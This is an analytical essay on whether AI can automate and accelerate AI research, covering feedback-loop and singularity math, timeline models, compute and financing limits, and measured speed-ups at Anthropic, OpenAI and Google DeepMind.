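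If every cycle takes at least a day, only a finite number of cycles can happen before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so the total stays finite no matter how quickly the gains grow. An AI that improved by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after would be growing superexponentially, but it would never reach infinity, even if this pattern continued. A singularity requires cycles to shorten fast enough that infinitely many fit into a finite time. Cycles of two years, one year, six months and so on meet this condition because they add up to four years. Cycles of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on also shrink towards zero, but their total length grows without limit.

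Training a leading model can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. Eth and Davidson suggest that companies could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. A 30-fold gain could cut a training run to a third of its length and still leave a factor of ten for making the model better. This would speed up progress for a while, but Ord thinks it very unlikely that companies could bring the time between model generations close to zero. He considers it plausible that AI would first improve exponentially at the speed of human research, then faster than exponentially while AI shortens the time between generations, then exponentially again at a much higher rate, and finally level off.

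His argument also implies that an estimate of r above 1 over a few years is only modest evidence that growth will reach a singularity, because that depends on the returns at every later level of ability. The forecasts for 2027 to 2030 don't require a singularity, though. As Ord notes, AI that only made research ten times as fast would deliver a decade of human progress every year.

### How timeline models use the loop

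The equations above apply only once AI does all the research. Forecasting when that will happen requires modeling the years before, when AI does only part of the research. A timeline model projects AI's abilities a short way ahead, estimates how much faster researchers using that AI would improve software, and uses the faster rate to project the next step.

For example, suppose that at today's pace of progress, AI would be able to do all AI research in two years, and that software accounts for 46% of progress, as in Tadepalli's calculation for time horizons. If AI makes software progress 1.5 times as fast over the first half of the remaining progress, overall progress is 0.54 + 0.46 × 1.5 = 1.23 times as fast, and that half takes 9.8 months instead of 12. If software progress is three times as fast over the second half, overall progress is 1.92 times as fast, and that half takes 6.3 months.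 Full automation then arrives after 16 months instead of 24. The factors of 1.5 and 3 are relative to today's pace, which already includes AI's help, so measuring them against the pace before AI would count that help twice.

Assumptions about the feedback loop can change a forecast by years. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the December 2025 version of the AI Futures Project's model, put the full automation of coding 3 to 5 years later than the group's previous model had, in large part because it assumed smaller speed-ups before full automation. The loop seems to matter less to the group's November 2026 dates, because when automation is that close, the loop can't shorten the wait by as much.

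Thomas Kwa built a simpler version, described in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). It has only eight parameters, according to METR's *Notes*, and deliberately conservative assumptions. With computing power and algorithms growing at their February 2026 rates, its median date for AI doing more than 99% of AI R&D was late 2032. This result doesn't require AI to automate coding completely or to surpass people in research taste, both of which the AI Futures Model required for its fast path to superintelligence by about mid-2031.

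In most of Kwa's simulations, research output is 300 to 3,000 times higher by 2035, and AI is between 1,000 and 10 million times as efficient. Over nine years, that is 10 to 23 doublings of efficiency, or one every 5 to 11 months on average. Forethought's estimate of the doubling time for 2025 was about six months. Research output therefore grows enormously while software progress averages a pace not far from the recent one, although it could be slow at first and much faster near the end. In this model, AI can come to do nearly all AI research without an explosion happening first.

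The feedback from AI improving AI could also become strong enough to sustain itself while people still do some of the work. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Whitfill and Cunningham (2026) use simple models to study whether AI could keep accelerating AI R&D with no growth in human labour or training compute. Citing this work, Chan and colleagues concluded that the productivity gains from automation had not yet reached the level this would require, but that newer systems were probably getting close.

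### Full automation with r below 1

A forecast that AI will do all AI research by 2028 can be right even if r is well below 1. Extending METR's latest trend gives a time horizon of one work-year in the summer of 2028, and that calculation doesn't use r. If the trend continues and a one-work-year horizon is enough to automate AI research, the forecast will be right, and a low r would affect progress after that point.

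Progress would probably speed up at first, because so many AIs would start doing research at once. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers can generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of text) per day. An AI used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks of up to eight hours, so those computers could do the daily work of about 20 million researchers. The figure could be ten times too high or too low, and it assumes that an AI as good as an expert would cost no more to run than today's systems.

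We can't use the basic equation to estimate how much this would speed up progress, because it leaves out that some problems can't be solved until others are, and that experiments take time. With λ at 0.7, it implies that a workforce 1,000 times larger would work 126 times as fast, and that an infinite workforce would make infinite progress at once. Eth and Davidson guessed that the doubling time of software efficiency would fall from about six months to one or two months.

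They also worked out what would follow if the doubling time fell to one month and r were 0.7, ignoring crowding. Each doubling would then take 35% longer than the last. After the first 30 days, the next doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so AI software becomes about 30 times as efficient in ten months, instead of the two and a half years it would have taken at the earlier pace. The seventh doubling takes six months, which means the original pace returns within about 20 months. In this scenario, full automation arrives as forecast but does not produce lasting acceleration.

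A high r would not guarantee automation either, because extra research labour might yield large returns while AI remained unable to choose worthwhile problems. An explosion also does not require full automation. In Tadepalli's model, people always keep some share of the tasks, but progress can still accelerate without limit if that share shrinks fast enough.

A low r could delay automation by slowing the trend that leads to it. While people do most of the research, software progress needs a growing research staff, and Tadepalli estimates that the staff at leading companies has recently grown about 2.4-fold a year. Three more years at that rate would make it 14 times as large. If the staff's logarithmic growth rate halved and AI labour did nothing to make up for it, software progress would eventually slow by half too. Software accounts for 46% of the growth in time horizons, so their doubling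 time would lengthen from 3.6 months to 4.7. Even if the full slowdown happened immediately, time horizons would reach one work-year in early 2029 instead of the summer of 2028.

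## Can limits on computing power and money stop the growth?

AI companies use computing power, or compute, to train larger models, which has driven much of the growth in time horizons so far. They also use it to run experiments, because researchers usually have to try an idea to learn whether it works. If compute grows more slowly, the growth in time horizons should slow down before AI automates research. If a shortage of experiments limits progress, automation may speed it up much less than the number of AI researchers would suggest.

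### How much of the progress came from compute

The compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. Training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year, and chips have recently delivered 49% more performance per dollar each year, which multiplies out to roughly the same growth. The power needed to train a leading model has doubled every year, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, even though chips become about 40% more energy-efficient each year.

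Part of this growth comes from training runs, which have become 1.4 times longer each year. Epoch AI expects them to reach about nine months by around 2027, after which longer runs would stop making economic sense. Fivefold annual growth would then slow to about 3.6-fold, unless companies made up the difference with more chips.

Better algorithms have added to the effect of compute. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of how fast that efficiency grows, from 1.5-fold a year for pretraining small models to tenfold for all stages of training, and use threefold in their own calculation. Because the two factors multiply, their shares of the growth are measured on a logarithmic scale. Compute accounts for 59% of the growth in effective compute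 if algorithms improve threefold a year and 41% if they improve tenfold. Tadepalli's figure for time horizons, which the previous section used, is 54%.

These shares understate the importance of compute if companies needed it to find the better algorithms in the first place.

### What a compute slowdown would do to time horizons

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, took that possibility to its limit. In their model, the time horizon depends on effective compute, and the only input to better algorithms is compute for experiments. Research staff make no difference. Since horizons and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, the model implies that

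future horizon growth = past horizon growth × (future compute growth / past compute growth).

These growth rates are all measured on a logarithmic scale, so halving the growth of compute means going from 5 times a year to about 2.2 times a year. The horizon would then take twice as long to double.

To check one part of the model, Whitfill and colleagues compared language models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models in a family share their training methods, so differences between them mostly reflect compute. The logarithm of the horizon rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute over about four orders of magnitude, with a similar slope in both families. The gains levelled off a little for the largest models. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that two families are too few to be conclusive.

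Whitfill and colleagues then used OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. This moved the projected date for a one-month horizon at 50% success from 2029 to 2033. At 80% success, the projected date was seven years later than a simple extrapolation gives.

Those dates are outdated because they are based on the horizons of 2025 and a doubling time of seven months. Recent models can finish 40-hour tasks, and the horizon reaches a work-month before 2028 at either rate in the table below. The table shows how halving compute growth in January 2028 would affect when the horizon reaches a work-year.

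| Doubling time before 2028 | Work-year with no slowdown | Work-year with the slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | July 2028 | February 2029 |
| 196 days | November 2029 | October 2031 |

The slowdown causes a delay of seven months in the first case and almost two years in the second, because a slower trend still has further to go when the slowdown begins. The model probably overstates both delays. Kwa and colleagues also expected limits on compute to slow the horizon's growth "somewhat", but thought that companies would partly compensate by investing more in algorithms. The model doesn't allow for this because it counts only experiments.

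### When compute growth is likely to slow

The leading companies' compute has been growing faster than the world's total. OpenAI's data centres had 0.2 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Because its chips also improved, OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold each year, while the world's total tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

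A company's computing power can grow faster than the world's total only until the company uses most of that total. Together, OpenAI and Anthropic had 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they quadruple theirs every year while the total triples, they will have about 80% within five years. The five largest developers together had somewhat less than half at the end of 2025. If all five grew that fast from a starting share of one half, they would have all of the world's AI compute by the middle of 2028 and could no longer outpace the total.

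After that, they could grow only as fast as chip production. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, down from about sixfold in 2023. Under Whitfill and colleagues' formula, a fall from fourfold to 2.5-fold growth would lengthen a doubling time from 3.6 to 5.4 months.

To keep up fourfold growth instead, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year, even with better chips. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, it would spend over $8 trillion in 2030, or nearly 8% of what the world economy produces today. Epoch AI considers this feasible only if AI has begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

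Computing power would keep growing even if spending stayed flat. Suppose the world's compute has just tripled in a year, from 1 unit to 3, and companies then spend the same amount every year on chips that improve by 49% a year. Ignoring chips that wear out, they would add about 3 units in the next year, doubling the total to 6, and 4.4 in the year after, multiplying it by 1.7. Measured in doublings per year, a freeze on spending would therefore cut the growth rate of compute by about a third in its first year and by half in its second.

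### Money, votes, chips and power in late 2026

Money looks like the nearest limit. The largest cloud companies expected to spend nearly $700 billion on capital investments in 2026, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026). Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that, as of June, five of them (Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle) were on course to start investing more than their operations bring in from the third quarter of the year. They would then have to use up savings, borrow or sell shares.

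Selling shares has since become less attractive. The main index of American chip stocks lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St. (December 2026). Reuters (November 2026) reported that investors were worried about financing and the returns on AI spending. In August, Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concluded from Anthropic's plans that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. That conclusion is weaker evidence now because it predates the fall in share prices.

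Local opposition is growing too. On 3 November, American voters sided against data centres in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures, according to Political Wire (November 2026). Cunningham and colleagues cite a count of at least 20 projects cancelled because of local opposition in the first three months of 2026, and $85 billion of cancellations over three years. A one-gigawatt data centre costs about $38 billion to build, so $85 billion would build a little over two gigawatts. OpenAI alone expects to have more than ten gigawatts in 2027. Cancellations on this scale would relocate projects and delay some of them, but they are small compared with what the companies are building.

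Power and construction limit growth over a longer period, since a gigawatt-scale site takes about two years to build. The computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI, and now equals that of 1.5 million H100 chips, a common Nvidia model. At that pace it would reach about 6 million by January 2028. Meta's Hyperion, one of the largest sites under construction, should have the equivalent of 3.7 million by then. Unless somebody is building a larger site, growth at single sites will slow, although companies can also spread a training run over several sites.

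The companies had not cut back by the autumn. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, shipped twice as much computing power in the third quarter as in the second. Customers want more than the industry can supply. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimated that demand for AI output was growing about tenfold a year and supply three- to fourfold. This demand helps companies raise money, but it also gives them a reason to move chips from research to serving customers.

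Because data centres take time to build, a loss of confidence in late 2026 would mostly affect sites due to open in late 2028 or later. The effect could come sooner if companies left finished buildings partly empty, since servers make up about 60% of a data centre's total cost. Limits on money and power are therefore a fairly weak objection to forecasts for 2027 and a much stronger one to forecasts for 2030.

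### What happens when thinking is no longer scarce

The memory chips shipped for AI through 2027 could run between 33 and 171 million leading AI agents at once, according to an estimate listed by Epoch AI. If AI can do research, research labour could become plentiful very quickly. The compute for experiments would not grow with it, and chips used to run AI researchers would be unavailable for experiments.

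Amdahl's law, from computer engineering, gives the simplest limit. If a fraction p of the work becomes s times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

Suppose a research project takes ten days, nine for thinking and coding and one for waiting while the models train. An AI that does the first nine days' work instantly cuts the project to one day, which is 10 times faster, and a better AI can't shorten it further. An AI that does the same work 10 times faster makes the project only 5.3 times faster. If training takes five of the ten days, doing the rest instantly only doubles the project's speed.

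Amdahl's law assumes that the researcher runs the same experiments as before. Somebody with unlimited time to think might run fewer and better ones. Economists describe this kind of replacement with a production function. With equal shares for the two inputs, it is

research output = (½ K^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)),

where K is compute for experiments and L is research labour, both relative to today. Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between the two. At σ = 0 they work only in a fixed ratio, like cars and drivers, so more labour alone achieves nothing. If σ is below 1, extra labour helps up to a ceiling. If σ is 1 or more, there is no ceiling. (At exactly 1 the formula becomes the square root of K × L.)

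| σ | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.61 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | no limit |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 35 | no limit |

Tadepalli took the value of 0.61, with a range from 0 to 0.83, from an Epoch AI model of automation in the whole economy. He applied it to research tasks split between people and AI, and his model leaves out shortages of compute for experiments. So 0.61 is a plausible value to calculate with, but nobody has measured it for AI experiments.

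The ceiling is very sensitive to this number. At 0.83, the top of Tadepalli's range, unlimited labour raises output about 30-fold instead of threefold. The ceiling also depends on how costs are split between labour and compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that researchers' pay is about a third of the cost of developing a model. If compute makes up the other two thirds, the ceiling at σ = 0.61 falls to 1.9 times the original output.

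The speed-ups that companies report today are too small to show which row is right. In spring 2026, Todd estimated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that making AI researchers 1.6 times as productive would make overall progress about 1.2 times as fast, because progress also needs compute. The formula gives 1.24 for a σ of 0.61 and 1.26 for a σ of 1. The rows give clearly different results only when labour has grown many times over, which is the situation the forecasts are about.

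Any ceiling on research output also rises with compute. If σ is 0.61 and AI makes labour unlimited, research output jumps to three times its old level, then doubles each time compute for experiments doubles. Progress could therefore be fast for years even if faster research didn't lead to still faster research.

### Two estimates of σ that contradict each other

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They assumed that each company picks the cheapest mix of researchers and compute for the research it wants done. Under this assumption, if researchers become twice as expensive relative to compute, a company will use 2^σ times as much compute per researcher. That is about 1.4 times as much if σ is 0.5, and 6 times as much if σ is 2.58.

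Their data cover 2014 to 2024, with 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Compute became far cheaper relative to researchers, and compute per researcher rose even faster than its relative price fell. This gives a σ of 2.58, so labour could easily replace compute.

But the companies' models also grew enormously in those years. If an experiment has to be nearly as large as the latest model to be informative, progress depends on how many experiments of that size a company can afford. The price of such experiments rose faster than researchers' wages. When Whitfill and Wu allowed for this, they estimated σ at −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in their economic model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra thinking is worthless without extra experiments.

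The second result depends heavily on a guess. Whitfill and Wu had one report of OpenAI's research compute, for 2024, which put it at a third of the company's training compute. They applied that ratio to every company in every year. This amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed, so the data could not show companies trading experiments for researchers. Whitfill and Wu warn that this estimate in particular "could be badly wrong". The first result rests on better data but is also flawed. If raw compute were the right measure, accounting for model size should not have changed the answer, but doing so changed it completely.

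If σ is above 1, whether progress keeps accelerating depends on the returns to research discussed in the previous section. If σ is below 1, software research alone could produce an explosion only if ideas became easier to find so quickly that even a fixed team of people could produce one. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible.

More data of the same kind wouldn't help much, because all of it comes from a time when people did the thinking. Cunningham and colleagues propose giving research teams random amounts of labour and compute, then comparing their progress. As a cheaper substitute, companies could ask their managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

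### Getting more from the same computers

People who expect fast progress have several replies to the shortage of experiments. One is to make the experiments smaller. If a result from a model a thousandth the size of the largest also holds for the largest, the compute for one full-size run is enough for a thousand experiments. But companies already do this, and Whitfill and Wu show that a fixed saving of this kind does not change their conditions for an explosion. AI researchers would have to keep finding ways to learn more from ever smaller models.

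AI systems could also choose experiments better. If one experiment in ten now leads to an improvement, a researcher who always picked a successful one would get ten times as many improvements from the same computers. This may be the largest gain available, but it depends on research judgement, where the evidence for AI's ability is weakest.

A third reply is that software can become more efficient. Forethought points out that better algorithms have reduced the compute needed for experiments and training runs in the past, so automated research could ease its own compute shortage. Whitfill and Wu object that the same algorithms also improve the best models, so an experiment at the new frontier takes as much compute as one at the old frontier did. This objection holds only for experiments that must keep up with the frontier, and a company could still use the saved compute to run more experiments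 at a fixed size. But some efficiency gains are limited. If a program already uses half of what a chip can do, perfect code can only double its speed.

Companies also have to be willing to give chips to automated researchers. Nathan Lambert, a language-model researcher, doubted that they would be in Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, a reply to *AI 2027*. He wrote that compute was scarce in all the top companies and that most of it went to fairly well-understood improvements for the next model. OpenAI has since been more willing than he expected. According to figures that Cunningham and colleagues quote, the share of its research compute that runs coding agents grew 100-fold in the six months to July 2026. OpenAI did not publish the starting share, which may have been tiny.

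### Training time, and methods that need scale

Some experiments can't be sped up by running more of them at once. If a company took three months to train each leading model and had to learn from one before starting the next, it could complete about eight between now and the end of 2028.

Companies release models faster than that. Todd notes that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 less than three months after Opus 4.5, and Mythos two months after that. Companies can train several models at once, and they can train an existing model further instead of starting again. But overlapping runs compete for the same chips, and the later run starts before anyone has learned from the earlier one. The length of a training run therefore limits how quickly fundamental changes can build on one another, but it matters less for improvements that can be added to a finished model.

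A harder problem is that some algorithms help large models far more than small ones. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by Hans Gundlach's team that pretraining became 1.5 times as efficient each year for small models and 2.5 times for the largest. An AI researcher who tests ideas on small models would therefore discard some of the best ideas, which weakens the reply about smaller experiments.

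Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with the formula

capability = min(A, T) × T,

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If T is 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100. Raising A from 10 to 1,000 then adds nothing, because the model is too small to use the better algorithms. Doubling T to 20 would raise capability to 400. In such a world, a sudden abundance of AI researchers would soon exhaust what today's computers allow, and progress would wait for new ones.

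Nobody knows how close real AI development is to this extreme, or whether algorithms have already caught up with the largest computers. The wait for more compute is easier to estimate. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, a method that needs ten times the compute of today's largest training run would become feasible in about 17 months. If training compute grows only as fast as chip production does now, the wait would be two and a half years.

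## Is AI already speeding up AI research?

AI already does part of the research at the leading companies, so the fourth premise of the argument, that automation speeds up further progress, can now be checked against evidence. The companies count how much work AI does, staff estimate how much faster it makes them, and outsiders measure how quickly new models improve. The results differ greatly. In October 2026, Anthropic's staff said that AI made them about twelve times faster, while METR estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before.

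### How much of the work AI does

Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI R&D work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic had its own models rate the work, so any bias they have in judging Claude's contribution affects the estimate.

According to Mowshowitz, Benjamin Todd extended this curve and found that Claude would be leading Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and could be close to fully automating it by the end of that year. The date depends heavily on the shape of the curve because the record is so short. A straight line through 1% in February 2026 and 26% in August 2026 reaches 50% in February 2027 and 100% a year later. An exponential through the same points reaches 100% in November 2026. An S-curve, which suits a share that can't exceed 100%, passes 50% in October 2026 and 99% around June 2027. Even if Claude led all the work, people would still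 supervise it, which is one level short of full automation.

The share of work Claude leads also doesn't show how much faster research goes. Suppose researchers still do 100 hours of work, and Claude adds checks that would have taken a person another 35 hours and nobody used to bother with. Claude then leads 26% of the work, but the researchers are as busy as before.

OpenAI also reports that by mid-August its median researcher used over $600 of agent output a day at the prices customers pay, or about $150,000 over a working year. The heaviest-using tenth passed $7,000 a day, and in November Udinmwen reported up to $23,000 a day for top researchers. Agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day that a person worked, though this includes time spent on failed attempts. Researchers were also running more experiments each than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, but they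 might have run more anyway because the company's computing power had grown too. Some evidence of saved time doesn't depend on anybody's estimate. Several teams that held office hours to help colleagues with broken experiments had fewer visitors in 2026, and one team stopped holding them.

All of this is activity, which could increase a lot without a company building better models any sooner. OpenAI therefore also included an internal version of the ECI among the measures of output in its November report. Google DeepMind has its own capability index, which had risen at a steady rate, according to *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, October 2026). The company reported no significant speed-up in its progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend,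 which Google DeepMind attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, gave a different impression a few weeks later. He called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, in an interview covered in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, November 2026). The October report is better evidence because it compares the claim with a measured trend.

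The largest reported increases are in code output. Anthropic's staff each merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, though Anthropic called this figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (Infobae, October 2026) reports that by the third quarter, each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code as in 2024.

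Kwa (2026) argued that the eightfold figure still implied a labour uplift of more than two from coding agents alone. Labour uplift is the factor by which AI multiplies the useful work researchers do in a given time. If code and the rest of a researcher's work matter equally, and each can partly replace the other (σ = 1), producing eight times the code while doing the same amount of other work gives √8, or about 2.8, times the output. If code is useful only in a fixed ratio to the rest, researchers who produce eight times the code must also be doing eight times as much of their other work.

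Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagreed. The argument assumes that new code is as good and as concise as old code. The later figure makes that doubtful because, even allowing for the different baselines, code per engineer seems to have grown several-fold in a single quarter, with no sign that research did the same.

### Why feeling faster is poor evidence

Between February and June 2025, METR ran a randomised trial that compared developers' estimates of how much AI sped them up with its measured effect. Sixteen experienced open-source developers worked through 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. They took 19% longer when they could use it, although they had expected it to make them 24% faster and still believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster.

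AI tools have improved a lot since then, but METR could not reliably repeat the measurement. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a second trial, which began in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools. More and more developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. If these were the developers AI helped most, the trial would understate AI's effect. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably changed who volunteered, and it couldn't reliably time people who ran several agents at once. After talking to participants, Becker and colleagues thought AI was probably speeding developers up more in early 2026 than it had a year earlier, but they considered their data too unreliable to say by how much.

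METR (2026) also tried an easier method on seven of its own technical staff. It used a language model to estimate, from 5,305 records of their work with Claude Code, how long an experienced engineer would have taken without AI. The estimates were between 1.5 and 13 times as long as the staff had actually spent. The method counts only tasks that the staff chose to give to Claude, some of which they might never have done by hand.

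People's answers depend on whether the question is about speed or value. In METR's May survey (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but median estimates of the value of their work with AI were only 1.4 to 2 times as high as without it. Someone who makes a chart in ten minutes instead of an hour is six times faster, but may spend the saved time making more charts of little value. Respondents also estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025. METR's trial was running at that time and found that AI slowed participants down, though it involved different people and tasks.

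Anthropic's surveys have the same weakness. In February 2026 the company asked 16 staff how much more productive Claude Opus 4.6 made them, and their answers ranged from 30% to 700%, with a mean of 152%. The same month its chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the total speed-up from coding models at 15–20%. METR (2026) reviewed the staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that it provided little evidence about the overall risk. The sample was small, the questions were coarse and poorly framed, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

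The twelvefold figure from October is no more reliable. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that it is an average from informal Slack polls, in which staff voted with emoji reactions on how much faster the best internal model made their own work. METR treated it as very loose evidence.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Measuring the models themselves avoids relying on self-reports. METR did this at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. It interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but it used Anthropic's models for free, mostly for data analysis. Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR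 saw scores for unreleased models but did not ask to try them.

Its main measure was Anthropic's internal index, the AECI. METR found that the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At the earlier pace, the past year's progress would have taken about two years. For unreleased models, METR could use the date when most of Anthropic's staff got access. Mowshowitz notes that a previous estimate, which left out the newest internal models, was about 1.7. He adds that the public models alone would fit a single jump when Claude Mythos Preview arrived, with no lasting change of pace, but that this is hard to believe given the newer internal models.

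The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR tried different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. If the scale places hard tasks further apart, recent models appear to have improved more than earlier ones did.

The figure falls to 1.4 when other developers' models are included. According to Bot Mutiny, METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. A slow stretch at Anthropic before late 2025 could also make the later rise look larger. Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

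METR, which saw Anthropic's compute data, was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Mythos Preview, had suggested that the model's jump might come from an unusually large training run, in which case the pace would later fall back. People METR interviewed suggested several other causes. One researcher said that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

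METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but that other factors had played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. If the total speed-up is 1.9 times and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, the speed-up from AI is about 1.7 times, the figure the AI Futures Project used for its new dates. If the total is 1.4 times, the same calculation gives about 1.3.

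The 80% is the judgement of a few well-informed people, unlike the 1.9, which is a measurement, though one with known weaknesses. Outsiders can't check the 80% because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence to avoid helping other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to verify. METR also said that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even seeing all of it would not settle the question.

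The redactions matter because Anthropic's public statements have lagged behind its private ones. In August it said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. Benzinga (2026) reported that the company had become less confident of this because its tests were saturating. In the private version of its report, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and said that a figure above two was plausible. METR used one of the indicators in that version to calculate that progress was 1.97 times as fast.

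Anthropic's safety policy sets a formal threshold that is met when progress doubles and AI is plausibly the cause. The company wrote in its securities filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

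### Did Anthropic only catch up with OpenAI?

A writer who uses the name nostalgebraist challenged METR's explanation in a November 2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts, by splitting the public ECI by company. The industry's best scores began to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when reasoning models arrived, and nearly all of that acceleration came from OpenAI. Anthropic's scores showed no such change in 2024 but also began to rise about twice as fast in late 2025. Each company's trend was roughly straight before and after its change.

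The usual explanation for OpenAI's jump is large-scale reinforcement learning that trains models to reason. Coding agents can't have caused it, because they were not good enough in 2024. nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's jump a year later should not have the same cause. If AI assistance had doubled the whole industry's pace on top of the doubling from reasoning, the best models should by now be improving four times as fast as before 2024. Instead, each company has doubled its pace only once.

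METR's findings are partly compatible with this. METR also thinks that causes other than AI were important in late 2025, and it noticed Anthropic's slow stretch before then. METR and nostalgebraist disagree about what has kept progress fast since. METR says that by October 2026 it was mostly AI, based on evidence that Anthropic redacted. Nostalgebraist's explanation fits the public evidence about as well, and it has the advantage of explaining both jumps with one cause.

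The catch-up explanation fits the timing less well. Other companies had published and copied methods for training reasoning models by early 2025, and Anthropic released reasoning models that year, well before its trend changed. It could still be that the gains come only once a company does such training at scale. If Anthropic was catching up, its pace should stay near the new level, and OpenAI, which has already had its jump, should not speed up again. If coding agents are the cause, both companies should keep accelerating as the agents improve.

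### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

OpenAI has since published evidence of a speedup there in 2026. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token of a text. Its loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that always gives the right token a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.69, and one that always gives it 80% has a loss of 0.22.

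*Perplexity and Intelligence* (OpenAI, 22 November 2026) reports the loss of OpenAI's base models on the company's own code, which the models had not been trained on. METR used these data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026) to calculate that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

Standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown. They describe loss as a floor that no model can get below, plus a gap that shrinks by a fixed percentage each time effective compute grows tenfold. If each tenfold increase removes 30% of the gap, a gap of 1 falls to 0.7 and then to 0.49, so the second increase achieves less than the first. For loss to fall seven times faster, effective compute would have to grow at least seven times as fast on a logarithmic scale. If it used to grow 15-fold a year (fivefold from compute and threefold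 from algorithms), it would now have to grow at least 15⁷-fold, or about 170 million-fold, a year. No company's compute grows that fast, so OpenAI must have found much better methods or data, or the test must have become easier for its models in some other way.

The second possibility is plausible. If a company trained on more code, or on code more like its own, its loss on this test would fall faster than its models improved in general. AI also now writes a great deal of code, which may be easier for models to predict than code written by people. A fall over less than a year could also reflect one or two large improvements rather than a new rate of improvement.

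Still, the record counts against the idea that catching up on reasoning training explains everything that happened in 2026. OpenAI made that jump in 2024, and loss measures base models, which have not yet had the reinforcement learning that teaches them to reason. (Reasoning models can write training data for base models, so the two are not wholly separate.)

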